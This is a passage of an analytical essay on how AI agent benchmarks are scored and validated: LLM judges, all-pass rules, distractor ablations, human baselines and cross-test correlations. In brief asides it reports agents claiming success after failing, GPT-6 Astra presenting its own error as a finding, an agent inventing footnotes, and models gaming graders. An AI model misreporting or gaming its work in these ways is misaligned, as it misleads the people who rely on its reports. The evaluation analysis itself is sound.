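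Peng and colleagues found two kinds of error common among judges. A judge may accept partial evidence as if it met the whole criterion, or may add a demand that the criterion doesn't contain, such as particular wording. In the renewal task, a judge might approve "all three customers receive a quote" after seeing only two quotes, or reject a correct quote because it doesn't cite the memo.

A judge's accuracy also depends on how evaluators use it. When Peng and colleagues asked for verdicts on four or five criteria of a coding task at once, every judge they tested became less accurate, often by more than ten points. Asking the same judge three to five times and taking the majority verdict helped somewhat, but this can't correct an error the judge makes every time. Checking one model's verdicts against another's is more useful, because different models often make different errors. On average,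 the errors of three leading judges overlapped by only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding tasks.

Combining several judges helps most if they vote on each criterion and the majority verdicts determine whether the task passes. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), a leaderboard for LAB, instead averages the task pass rates from two judges. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* does much the same with three. If one of the three wrongly rejects a single criterion, a flawless memo loses a third of its credit, whereas a majority vote on that criterion would have preserved full credit. Averaging does reduce the influence of any judge that favours its own developer's models, although Artificial Analysis found little sign of such favouritism.

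Some scoring errors occur because the judge can't see all of the output. Vals AI found that its judges couldn't see tracked changes in Word documents, so they couldn't check edits that some criteria required. Anthropic fixed the same problem and also recovered some outputs that had been cut off. It estimates that the two corrections together raised all-pass scores by 0.5 to 1 percentage points.

Judges also score more accurately when they have access to the agent's environment. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that only read a record of the agent's work with judges that could also search the web or inspect the files and databases themselves. The judges with access averaged only 0.72 on the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrongly approved and wrongly rejected work, but this was 0.13 higher than the average for the others. Agents often report success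 after failing at office tasks, so a judge of these tasks should at least be able to open the mailbox and check whether the quote was sent.

Evaluators can check a judge by having experts grade a sample of the work without seeing its verdicts. Two experts should grade some of the same items, because their agreement with each other shows how much agreement to expect from the judge. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), which tests agents on software specifications, two human reviewers agreed on 89.6% of 852 criteria, and a single model judgment agreed with a reviewer on 89.9% on average. The majority verdict from nine model judgments matched the reviewers on 95.8% of the criteria where the two reviewers agreed.

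An all-pass score requires checking the judge's verdicts on whole tasks as well as on single criteria. In a sample of 100 runs from *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate mobile phones, the judge agreed with human annotators on 95.7% of criteria and 97.0% of task outcomes. Agreement on outcomes could be much lower for rubrics as long as LAB's. The most useful sample for LAB would include many memos that passed every criterion or failed only one, because a single wrong verdict can change their result.

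Agreement among model judges cannot replace expert judgment. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that rewriting rubrics for clarity, without human verdicts as a guide, made model judges agree more with each other but not with people. The judges may have settled on the same misreading.

### One wrong figure or one missing heading

Harvey defends all-pass scoring by arguing that legal work has no partial credit. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report that finds eight of ten risks in a deal is not 80% useful, since either of the missing two could change the price or surface after the sale has closed. The same applies to a tax return with one wrong figure. The mean criterion-pass rate can be high despite such an error if the task also has dozens of easy requirements. It is also a poor measure of how much review is needed, because a lawyer who doesn't know which issue is missing may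 have to read all the contracts again.

However, this argument only supports requiring all the important criteria, and LAB's rubrics also cover formatting. A memo with a badly formatted heading would fail just like one that overlooks a clause worth millions, even though a lawyer could fix the heading in a minute. Many firms would be glad to have an agent that produced a memo with only that flaw.

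The rule also makes scores very sensitive to mistakes in the rubric. Harvey removed 17 unsolvable criteria from its 120 held-out tasks, according to Vals AI. If each was in a different task, 14% of the tasks would have been impossible to pass legitimately. If those tasks have about as many criteria as the public ones, the 17 criteria would have lowered the mean criterion-pass rate by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

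Competent professionals may not meet every criterion either. *FinProBench* (2026) graded professionals' work on 20 financial tasks, using rubrics written without reference to that work. The professionals averaged 73.7, and three AI agents averaged about 70. These rubrics describe what a role requires in general, so a professional might do better on LAB's task-specific ones. Still, a 24% pass rate on LAB can't show how far an agent falls short of a lawyer until lawyers have taken it under the same rules.

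All-pass scoring can also be too lenient, because a memo can meet every criterion and still contain an invented fact that no criterion mentions. Artificial Analysis now compares each LAB deliverable with its source documents and gives no credit for a task if the deliverable contains a made-up claim that would mislead the reader on a substantive point. Muse Spark 1.3 meets slightly more of the criteria than Astra for Law 6.2 (96.0% versus 94.4%), but it averages far more such claims per task (1.68 versus 0.03) and scores lower (8.9% versus 20.8%).

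A better rule would require an agent to meet every essential criterion and would report the share of the other criteria it met. Artificial Analysis describes a similar rule in FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark that gives a score of zero for failing any "blocking" check. Experts would have to choose the essential criteria before seeing any model's results, or the developer could pick the ones that suit its ranking. For the renewal task, the essential criteria would be the recipient, the price, the discount and the absence of unauthorised offers. Existing benchmarks could also report how many tasks an agent fails by only one or two criteria, as Artificial Analysis does for LAB. That figure would help a law firm decide whether the agent's memos need a quick correction or a full second review.

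## Testing whether the distractors cause the failures

An evaluator can test whether the distractors caused an agent's failures by running an ablation, in which the agent does the same tasks without the distractors. A score alone does not show this, however the evaluator calculates it.

### Three versions of each task

Removing the distractors also shortens the task, and models tend to do worse on longer inputs even when none of the text is misleading. Comparing scores with and without distractors therefore mixes the effect of the distractors with the effect of length. An evaluator needs three versions of every task to separate the two.

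The clean version of the renewal task has one record per customer, the memo that sets the discount at 10%, and no email about discounts. The padded version adds harmless material of the same type and length as the distractors, such as the record of an unrelated customer, the company's travel policy and an email about parking. The distractor version replaces that padding with the stale Northgate record, the old discount policy and the 40% email. The drop in score from the clean to the padded version measures the effect of length, and the further drop to the distractor version measures the effect of distraction.

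Matching the length is harder for an agent than for a model that receives everything in one prompt, because an agent reads only what it opens. A search for "Northgate" returns the stale record but not the unrelated customer's, so the agent will probably read more in the distractor version even if both databases are the same size. The decoy causes that extra reading, so it counts toward the distraction gap. The harness should still log how much the agent reads, because an agent that ran out of steps needs a different fix from one that read both records and used the wrong one.

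The evaluator also has to check that the clean version still makes sense. If the memo begins "This replaces the March policy" but the March policy is gone, a careful agent may spend time looking for the missing file.

### A worked example

In an invented example, an evaluator runs an agent on 200 tasks, once without distractors and once with them. The agent passes 120 tasks (60%) without distractors and 90 (45%) with them, a drop of 15 percentage points.

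| | Passes with distractors | Fails with distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Passes clean | 80 | 40 |
| Fails clean | 10 | 70 |

The drop comes entirely from the 50 tasks whose result changed. If b tasks out of n get worse and c get better, the drop is (b − c)/n, and its 95% interval extends on either side by about

1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The margin of error here is 1.96 × √(50 − 4.5) / 200, or 6.6 points, so the interval runs from 8.4 to 21.6 points. If the 200 clean tasks and the 200 tasks with distractors were different tasks, the same pass rates would give a margin of 9.7 points. Running the same tasks with and without distractors is more precise because differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out.

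Distractors seldom help an agent, so the 10 tasks that it passed only with distractors are probably cases where it was unlucky in the clean run. Some of the 40 that it passed only without distractors would presumably also have changed between two clean runs. The evaluator can report a drop of 15 points but shouldn't present all 40 tasks as cases where a distractor fooled the agent. Running each version several times would show which results change reliably.

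If the agent passes 108 of the padded tasks (54%), length accounts for 6 points of the drop and distraction for 9. If 22 tasks got worse with padding and 10 got better, the interval around the 6 points would extend about 5.5 points either side, only just excluding zero. In this example, 200 tasks are plenty to detect the total drop but barely enough to separate the effects of length and distraction.

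### Increasing the number of distractors

A dose test checks whether more distractors cause more failures. The evaluator runs each task with one, two, four and eight distractors, and uses padding to keep the total length the same.

The way the pass rate falls as distractors are added can suggest a cause. If each distractor independently ruins 10% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, an agent that passes 60% of the clean tasks should pass 54% with one distractor, 49% with two, 39% with four and 26% with eight. A sharp fall at the first distractor and little change afterwards would suggest that the agent never checks which of two records is current, so one distractor is enough to mislead it. If the pass rate doesn't fall until there are eight distractors, the cause may be a search tool that shows only five results, so that the distractors push the right record off the list.

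Existing dose tests vary the number of distractors but not always the length. *MINTEval* (2026) inserted one, three or five distracting sentences between the facts in simple stories, and performance generally fell as the number rose. The sentences came either from novels or from the same kind of simple story. For a system that retrieves passages before answering, the sentences from novels were more harmful because the system retrieved them more often. Evaluators should therefore confirm that their padding is harmless to the particular system they are testing.

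The noise test in *DuMateBench* has four levels. The lowest keeps only the clutter from the original users' workspaces. The others add distractors based on about 35%, 65% and 100% of the files, up to limits of three, six and ten files per task. The test has no padded version, so it cannot show how much of the drop in scores came from having more files. Some of the added files have corrupted content, which might stop an agent without misleading it.

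### Strong and weak agents

An agent that does well on clean tasks and badly with distractors can do the work but has trouble deciding what to rely on, so its developer should look at how it checks dates, senders and duplicates. An agent that does badly on both versions has a more basic problem, and its score with distractors is weak evidence of how easily they mislead it. If it passes only 5% of the clean tasks, for example, its score can drop by at most five percentage points.

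DuMateBench has examples of both patterns among agent systems running on Opus 4.8. From the lowest to the highest noise level, Claude Code's score fell from 81.4 to 62.9 out of 100, while OpenClaw's fell from 58.2 to 48.7. OpenClaw lost about half as many points, but it scored lower at both levels, so the smaller drop is not a reason to choose it for cluttered workspaces. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, OpenClaw scored 78.9 at the lowest noise level, so its main problem with Opus 4.8 is probably how the two work together.

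An evaluator can compare agents of different strength by taking only the tasks each agent passes in clean runs, without distractors, and measuring how many it still passes when distractors are added. The evaluator should choose these tasks from one set of clean runs and measure the clean pass rate on another. Otherwise the selection includes lucky passes, which make the drop look bigger than it is. Choosing questions because models fail them causes the same bias in the opposite direction.

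### From maths problems to long documents

The best-known early ablations used school maths problems. GSM-IC (Shi and colleagues, 2023) added an irrelevant sentence to each problem. GSM-NoOp (2024) added statements that look relevant but don't change the answer. These experiments are easy to interpret because a single sentence adds too little length to matter much. They are mainly of historical interest now because the models were much weaker than today's and the distractor was part of the question, so the model could not avoid reading it.

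Misleading passages reduced some later models' accuracy on harder maths much more than others'. Lee and colleagues added such passages to AIME 2025, a set of competition problems. Accuracy fell slightly for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 87.7% to 83.2%, and for gpt-oss-120b, from 93% to 90%, but DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 76% to 41.4%.

In *Context Rot* (2025), Hong, Troynikov and Huber varied length and distractors separately. All three worked at Chroma, which builds retrieval software for AI applications and therefore benefits if long inputs are a problem. They hid a sentence in a long text and asked 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, a question that only this sentence answered. They kept the question the same while testing eight text lengths and 11 positions for the sentence.

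One question was about the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate, and the answer was to write every week. The four distractors were advice from a college professor, advice from a high school classmate, the worst advice from a college classmate, and advice the narrator no longer thought was the best. Hong and colleagues ran the test with no distractors, with one, and with all four.

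Performance fell as the text grew, even without distractors. One distractor lowered it further, and four lowered it more. Distractors also lowered performance more in longer texts. This complicates the three-version design, because its estimate of how much length and distraction each contribute holds only at the length tested. An agent that copes with a decoy among 30 files may not cope with the same decoy among 3,000.

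In one of the settings, the advice from high school lowered performance more than the other distractors did. If a dose test always adds its distractors in the same order, a drop caused by one especially harmful distractor could therefore look like an effect of the number of distractors. All 18 models also did better when the sentences of the surrounding text were in random order than when they were in their original order, so padding made of jumbled sentences would probably understate the effect of real documents.

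Hong and colleagues also found that, when the models failed, Claude models often said that they could find no answer, while GPT models were more likely to give a confident wrong one. Both count as failures, but only a wrong answer taken from a distractor is direct evidence that the distractor misled the model. The distractor experiment used one hidden sentence for each of two topics, so its findings are more useful as warnings about design than as estimates of how much distractors matter.

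Pham and colleagues tried larger numbers of misleading documents in LongSeal, a part of SealQA. Each of its 254 questions comes with one document that contains or implies the answer, and many others that look relevant but don't help. These are the results when the useful document came first:

| | 12 misleading documents | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average prompt length in tokens (word fragments) | 27,600 | 54,500 | 70,100 |
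| GPT-4.1 mini | 32.7% | 29.9% | 29.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 24.0% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 10.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |

The test in the table adds distractors without using padding to keep prompt length constant. The prompt more than doubles in length between the first and last columns, so GPT-4o mini's collapse could be due to length, distraction or both. GPT-4.1 mini, a newer model, lost only about three points.

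Pham and colleagues also gave some models only the useful document. GPT-4.1 answered 48% of the questions correctly, DeepSeek-R1 49.2% and o3-mini 56.7%. These are mostly different models from those in the table, so subtracting one set of figures from the other would not measure the effect of the distractors. Still, these models failed about half of the questions without any distractors. Someone who saw only the results with 30 documents would probably attribute many more failures to the distractors than they caused.

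Lee and colleagues ran an experiment close to the three-version design. They compared seven models' results on 11 clean tests with the same models' results after random or misleading additions to those tests. A language model wrote the misleading passages to suit each question. One of the 11 tests is the retail part of TauBench, in which an agent uses tools to handle customers' requests. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

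| Condition | Average of the 11 scores | TauBench retail |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80.2 | 74.8 |
| Random document | 74.2 | 70.4 |
| Random chat history | 67.3 | 40.0 |
| Misleading passage | 57.0 | 25.2 |

The average drops by about 23 points in total. With the random documents as padding, irrelevant text accounts for 6 of these points and distraction for 17, but with the random chats the figures are 13 and 10 respectively. Both calculations assume that the added texts are about equally long. The split evidently depends heavily on the choice of padding, so an evaluator should try more than one kind and report all the results. In TauBench's airline tasks, Gemini even did slightly better with the misleading passages (44%) than with either kind of random text (40%).

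The largest drop Lee and colleagues report, about 80%, depends on their use of the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can pull down sharply. The small model with that drop, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, fell from 10.2% to 0.8% on the retail tasks, and this one result dominates its mean. With the arithmetic mean, the model's score falls from 48.5 to 26.8, a smaller but still serious drop of about 45%.

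Lee and colleagues also gave models a retriever, a calculator and other tools. The tools improved performance on the clean tests but worsened it when the input was noisy. They attribute this partly to agents relying on whatever their tools return and carrying early mistakes through later steps. If they are right, results from single prompts may understate how much distractors reduce agents' performance.

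### Decoy tools, files and records

The office benchmarks with the most deliberate traps lack this evidence. Shepard and Salimans report no run of AutomationBench's tasks with the decoys removed. The closest comparison is with a separate set of simple tasks that have explicit instructions and none of the usual noise. Haiku 4.5 scored 97% on those tasks and 1.5% on the benchmark itself. This shows that the harness works, but not how much of the difference is due to the decoys, because the simple tasks also have easier instructions and fewer complications of other kinds. Deccan AI's consulting benchmark has no runs without its traps either. Anyone could run this test on AutomationBench, since 600 of its tasks are public and the decoys are entries in simulated databases that an evaluator can delete.

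Several groups published ablations on agents in other settings in 2026. *PHMForge* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on industrial maintenance tasks, such as predicting when an engine will fail. Each task needs three to seven software tools, and the agent also sees two to four plausible tools that don't fit. The pass rate fell by 21.3 points when agents had to find and load the right dataset themselves instead of receiving it with the question, but this drop doesn't measure the effect of the unsuitable tools. To measure that, an evaluator would have to run the tasks without those tools, and again with the same number of obviously irrelevant tools in their place, because a list containing only the right tools reveals much of the method.

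*WorkWorlds* (Hua and Lian, 2026) describes the experiment closest to office work, which used a pharmaceutical company's donated records, rewritten to remove identifying details. Two experts with more than ten years in the industry turned eight events from the company's history into tasks. Each expert also picked the files an agent would need for each task, a median of nine. Three agents then did the tasks with either an expert's selection or all the files the employee in that job could see, which for some jobs was 775.

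The agents met 76.7% of the requirements with only the selected files and 68.0% with all the files. The drop of 8.7 points has a 95% interval from 1.0 to 15.6, which is wide because there are only eight tasks. The agents opened the necessary evidence for 90.4% of the requirements with the selected files, but for only 72.8% with all the files. When they opened it, they met 82.7% of the requirements with the selected files and 84.2% with all the files. The extra files apparently made the right documents harder to find, but did little to mislead agents that had found them. The evidence that they did little to mislead is only suggestive, because the requirements whose evidence an agent finds among 775 files may be the easier ones.

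Hua and Lian's results also show that "clean" is a matter of judgement. Swapping one expert's selection for the other's changed a task's score by 6.6 points on average, almost as much as the clutter did. On one task, agents did worse with either expert's selection than with all the files. The selected files also narrowed Grok 4.6's gap behind Claude Opus 5, from 14.2 points with all the files to 7.7.

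In *LEGION*, Amouyal, Glick and colleagues (2026) at the company Legion Security found that adding decoy records had almost no effect. Their agents investigate a cyberattack by searching hundreds of thousands of logged events. The simulator includes decoys, which are harmless events that look suspicious, such as a login from abroad by an employee who is travelling. Tripling the number of decoys lowered precision, the share of reported signs of attack that were genuine, from 0.69 to 0.67. Tripling the total number of events lowered it slightly more, to 0.65.

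This result is only limited evidence against distraction as the cause of the failures. The baseline already contained look-alikes, and an agent already misled by a few may not do much worse with three times as many. The simulator also limits how many look-alikes of each kind an employee can have, so the real increase may have been less than threefold. The comparison covers one type of agent in one simulated company. A run with no look-alikes would be more useful than one with even more.

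*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao et al., 2026) measured what agents do rather than whether they succeed. It used 43 cases in which an agent must gather evidence before taking an action such as issuing a refund, and withheld one decisive record. Agents should not act without that record, but each of the three tested still acted in about half of the cases. Adding irrelevant records to the available evidence led the agents to make 1.0 to 1.2 more lookups per case, with no clear change in how often they acted. With so few cases, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate change.

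In the same cases, Lin and colleagues tried a misleading message in which the requester said that someone had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory. This made the agents less willing to act, contrary to what one would expect. Two of the agents went from acting in 23 of the 43 cases to 6, and the third went from 20 to 10. Designers cannot assume that a trap will push agents in the intended direction, which is another reason to test each type separately. In the renewal task, the 40% email might even make an agent more careful about discounts.

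The placement of a distractor matters too. *No More, No Less* (2026) tested command-line agents with distractors that tempted them into unnecessary actions. Agents acted on a distractor 9 to 19 points more often when it appeared next to a cue that was useful for the real task than when it appeared alone. An unauthorised discount request would therefore probably be more effective in an email that also gave Northgate's correct new address. An evaluator who deleted that whole email to make a clean version would also remove the address, and could misjudge the effect of the discount request alone.

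### Effective traps and realistic ones

Even a perfect ablation shows only that the distractors changed the score. An unfair distractor can also change it, often more than a fair one does. For example, if a capable agent could reasonably choose the Northgate Dental Group record, deleting that record will probably raise the pass rate. The evaluator would then measure a large distraction effect, although the real fault is an ambiguous task. Each distractor therefore has to pass the fairness test before the size of its effect means much.

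Planted decoys may also cause different failures from ordinary clutter. In Hua and Lian's experiment, the clutter had accumulated while people did their jobs, and it mainly hid the evidence. A benchmark full of near-identical names and superseded notices mostly tests whether an agent chooses correctly among documents it has found. Finding and choosing both matter, but an agent trained only to choose might improve little in a company like the one in the experiment. The experiment covered one company and eight tasks, which is too few to establish how general this difference is.

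An ablation also cannot show how often a distractor occurs in real work. Suppose a duplicate customer record lowers an agent's pass rate on a renewal task by 15 points. On a benchmark that puts a duplicate in every task, the agent's overall pass rate would drop by the full 15 points. If one in 20 real renewals involves a duplicate, the drop across all renewals would be only 0.75 points.

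## Comparing scores with people and real work

An ablation can show that the stale Northgate record caused an agent's failure, but it compares the agent only with itself, and an experienced salesperson might have used the same record. To judge how much the failure matters, evaluators need to know how people do on the same tasks, how the same agents do at real jobs, and whether other tests give similar results.

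### Giving the tasks to people

A human baseline is the score that qualified people get on a benchmark's tasks with the same files, tools and time as the agent. Without one, readers may assume that a competent person would score close to 100%, which is often wrong. According to Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?*, people score about 73% on OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks, and take a median of about 112 seconds. An agent that scores 70% on OSWorld is therefore close to the human baseline.

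Suppose five experienced sales employees try the renewal task and three of them send Northgate's quote to the old contact. With so few people, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%, so the evaluator learns more from their reasons than from the count. If the three see the evidence and agree that they should have checked the dates, the decoy is hard but probably fair. If they still defend their choice, perhaps because the supposedly stale record has the more recent invoice, the answer key needs rechecking. People who independently choose the same "wrong" record may have a good reason, since careless mistakes would probably differ from person to person.

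When most experts fall for a distractor, benchmark designers should investigate the task, but they don't always need to delete it. Fraudulent emails fool real employees, for example, and a company may want an agent that spots them better than its staff do. Designers who keep such a task should state that its pass mark is above ordinary human performance.

Testing people on the clean version as well would show whether the distractor causes their mistakes. Each version needs different people, because a person, unlike an agent, can't start the second version with no memory of the first. This makes the comparison somewhat less precise, since differences between the people no longer cancel out.

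Giving people the same tools can also be awkward. AutomationBench agents work through API requests, while a salesperson would use the same applications through their screens. Making the salesperson write API requests would mostly test programming. Letting them use the screens is closer to the comparison a company considering an agent would make, but then they wouldn't have to search for endpoints as the agent does. Equal time doesn't mean equal resources either. On AA-Briefcase, Claude Fable 5 cost more than $31 per task and DeepSeek V4 Flash about four cents, according to The Decoder.

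The main obstacle to getting a human baseline is probably money. If each task takes a professional seven hours, having three people do each of 200 tasks would take 4,200 hours. A random sample of 30 tasks would take 630 hours and still give a rough baseline for the whole set.

Few distractor-heavy office benchmarks have published a human baseline. The clearest example is Workspace-Bench, where experts using AI tools met 80.7% of the requirements, well above the best agent's score. Because the experts had AI help, this result doesn't show how well they would have done alone. They still missed about a fifth of the requirements, and it would be useful to know whether they made mistakes or whether nobody could reasonably have guessed those requirements.

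KWBench lacks a human baseline, and AutomationBench, AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf, DAYJOB: Tax, Harvey's LAB and Deccan AI's consulting benchmark appear to lack one too. Experts wrote or reviewed tasks for most of these, but reviewing a task with the answer key is much easier than having to find the right record. Outsiders could produce a baseline for AutomationBench or GDP.pdf, since both have public tasks.

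### GDPval's comparison with finished work

OpenAI's GDPval compares an agent's work directly with a professional's, so it needs no pass mark. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built its 1,320 tasks from their own work in 44 occupations (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). An average task takes an expert seven hours. For the 220 public tasks, other experts in the same occupation saw the request and its reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables. Each comparison took over an hour.

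Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models in the 2025 paper, with experts judging 47.6% of its deliverables at least as good as the professional's. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost mainly because they didn't follow instructions, and GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. The grading was not perfectly blind, because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. A win shows only that one deliverable was better than the other, and a client might have found both unacceptable.

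GDPval tasks can have many reference files, up to 17 in the public set, but the prompt gives the full context. Patwardhan and colleagues note that in real jobs it often takes effort to work out what the task is, and they found that models did worse with less context. A model that matches professionals on GDPval but fails on AutomationBench might be weak at finding and choosing material, or it might have failed because the two benchmarks use different tools and scoring. Telling these explanations apart would require an ablation.

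By February 2026, GPT-5.2 had matched professionals on GDPval and Claude Opus 4.6 had probably surpassed them, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), yet the economic effects of AI remained muted. Artificial Analysis still runs a version of GDPval, but outside its main index, which uses AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench and GDP.pdf for knowledge work.

Mercor has extended GDPval with new tasks and publishes scores on both sets:

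| Model | Original public tasks | Mercor's extension |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

Every model scores lower on the extension, possibly because it is harder. Mercor also sells training data and benefits if the public tasks no longer seem useful. But extra difficulty alone doesn't easily explain why Fable 5 ranks last on the public tasks and first on the extension. The other four models are within 1.5 points of one another on the public tasks, so GDPval's public score now barely distinguishes them.

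### Epoch AI's tests on its own jobs

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tried a more direct check, testing six models on real tasks that Epoch AI's own staff do. None met Epoch's standard for employees. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch's measure of general ability.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October round of testing with earlier models. The 11 tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each of the six models received roughly the context a new hire would get, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

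In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest score, meeting 65% of the rubric items on average. The rubric covers what Epoch would expect of an employee, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. At 65%, a person still has to find and fix the mistakes, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces of work from an employee.

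The models did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that needs judgement, although open-weight models struggled with both. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's style but crammed so much information into a graphic that it was hard to understand. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart.

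Epoch also dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. If all the tasks counted equally and this one had scored 100%, keeping it would have raised the average from 65% to about 68%. More importantly, the benchmark would have included one task that AI could take over. Removing solved tasks makes sense for tracking what is left to automate, but it lowers the score, just as choosing questions because models fail them does. Hong and colleagues do disclose the removal.

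The models attempted 11 tasks from one research organisation, once each, so small differences between their scores mean little. Epoch's researchers set the standard for their own jobs, so they know what good work looks like but have a personal stake in the result.

These results agree with the distractor-heavy benchmarks on one broad point, that strong models do much of a job but seldom finish all of it. On AA-Briefcase, for example, Fable 5 met over half of the requirements on average but fully solved very few tasks. The agreement isn't very surprising, since both tests check long lists of requirements.

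The faults seen on the benchmarks and in Epoch's trials overlap less. On AA-Briefcase, stronger models often miss details scattered over several sources. In Epoch's examples, models mostly misjudge their own work, and adding decoy records would not have exposed the crowded graphic. But GPT-6 Astra's mistake resembles the false reports of success on AutomationBench, because in both cases the agent failed to question its own result. In Epoch's smaller trial in February, Claude Opus 4.5 left some survey questions out of an article, much as AutomationBench agents processed only some of the emails on a list. ChatGPT's browser agent invented an article's footnotes while copying it to another site, and neither this error nor Claude's was caused by a planted trap.

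Epoch's and Zapier's rankings overlap too little to compare properly. Epoch's two leaders in October were tied, and Zapier leaves one of them, Fable 5.1, out of its domain rankings. GPT-6 Astra is second on Surge AI's GDP.pdf leaderboard, which is consistent with Epoch's result, but it would also rank high on most tests where strong models do well. Epoch or Zapier could find out whether their rankings agree by running the same six models on both sets of tasks.

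### Correlations between tests

If a benchmark measures how well agents handle distractors, its scores should agree with those of other tests of that skill more closely than general ability alone would predict. A benchmark that only ranks models by general ability adds little to a general index, even if it contains many distractors.

To check this, an evaluator lists the models that have scores on the benchmark (D), on another test of handling clutter (C) and on a general index (G). Spearman's rank correlation measures how similarly two tests order the models:

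ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and −1 means they are reversed. For the five models in Mercor's table, the squared differences add up to 24, so the correlation between the public tasks and the extension is −0.2. Removing Fable 5 raises it to 0.6. Because one model can change the result from slight disagreement to fair agreement, five models are far too few to tell whether the rankings agree.

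The Remote Labor Index compares AI work with a paid freelancer's. The Center for AI Safety reports an automation rate of 15.8% for Fable 5 and 8.3% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 also leads on Mercor's extension, while Opus 4.8 leads on the public tasks, so the Index is weak evidence for trusting the extension more. But this comparison covers only two models, and many of the Index's projects are in fields like video and 3D design.

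The next step is to remove the influence of general ability with a partial correlation. If r is the ordinary correlation between two tests, the partial correlation between D and C is

(r_DC − r_DG × r_CG) / √((1 − r_DG²)(1 − r_CG²))

Suppose D and C each correlate at 0.90 with the general index. If they correlate at 0.85 with each other, the partial correlation is 0.21, so general ability accounts for nearly all of the agreement. If they correlate at 0.95, the partial correlation is 0.74, which suggests that they share something more specific. With 10 models, however, the 95% interval around 0.74 runs from about 0.14 to 0.94.

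Most of the numbers come from published leaderboards. AA-Briefcase makes up 15% of the Artificial Analysis index, and AutomationBench and GDP.pdf make up 5% each, so correlating any of them with the whole index partly correlates a test with itself. Using the average of the index's coding, science and general categories instead avoids this.

The scores should also come from the same date. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that Epoch's index has GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Fable 5.1 at 164, but Mantell and Stewart report 169 and 166. Lee also reports that Astra leads on mathematics while Fable 5.1 leads on software engineering, 167 to 164. Agents in simulated offices depend heavily on tool calls, so an evaluator might want to control for coding ability separately. Otherwise, two office tests could agree because both reward good API requests.

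Models from one developer often share training data and methods, so 20 models from four developers provide much less evidence than 20 unrelated ones would. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* also describes blind spots shared by agents from different developers when they read company policy. Toloka sells training data, but the claim is plausible, and two tests of policy-reading could agree simply because the models fail in the same way. Recalculating the correlation with one developer left out at a time would show whether the result depends on a single developer's models.

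A more direct test would correlate the distraction gaps from ablations instead of the overall scores. If the agents that lose the most points to decoys on one benchmark also lose the most on another, general ability is a less likely explanation for the correlation. But each gap is the difference between two uncertain scores, so the test needs many tasks and repeated runs.

### When experts disagree about the work

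One objection is that real work has no clear answer key. Experts grading GDPval agreed with one another only 71% of the time. If one deliverable is always better and each grader independently picks it with probability q, two graders agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Ignoring ties, 71% agreement implies that each grader is right about 82% of the time. The majority of three graders would be right about 92% of the time, but only if their errors are independent. Shared preferences would make their errors correlated. For example, two experts who both favor polished slides could outvote a third who noticed a wrong figure.

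Grading errors also weaken correlations. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that is not random error. The standard formula in test theory estimates the observed correlation between two tests by multiplying the true correlation by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If a benchmark has a reliability of 0.9 and a small study of real work has 0.6, even a perfect relationship would appear as a correlation of about 0.73. A modest correlation with real work is therefore weak evidence against a benchmark unless the evaluator knows how reliable the real-work scores are.

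People also disagree about which work benchmarks should test. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in fields where they expect frontier models to matter most, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and leaves out government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra comes first on it but does badly at software engineering. If scores on a sales administration test agreed well with performance in real sales work, poor agreement with this benchmark would not be a fault in the test.

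The objection is a good reason not to treat any single study of real work as definitive, but it applies less to decisions people make for their own purposes. Epoch now uses AI for part of its charting because the charts are good enough, however a rubric might score them. For the renewal task, a sales manager could similarly compare an agent's quotes with the staff's for a few months, count the corrections to each, and then decide whether to keep checking.

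## Checking for tricks learned from the benchmark

Benchmark scores may reflect performance on real work when the benchmark is first released but stop doing so later, because developers can train new models on its public tasks or similar ones. A newer model might then pass the renewal task more often without being any better at renewals. It may have learned that every task contains a decoy, memorized the answers to public tasks, or found a way to satisfy the grading program without doing the work.

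### When suspicion pays

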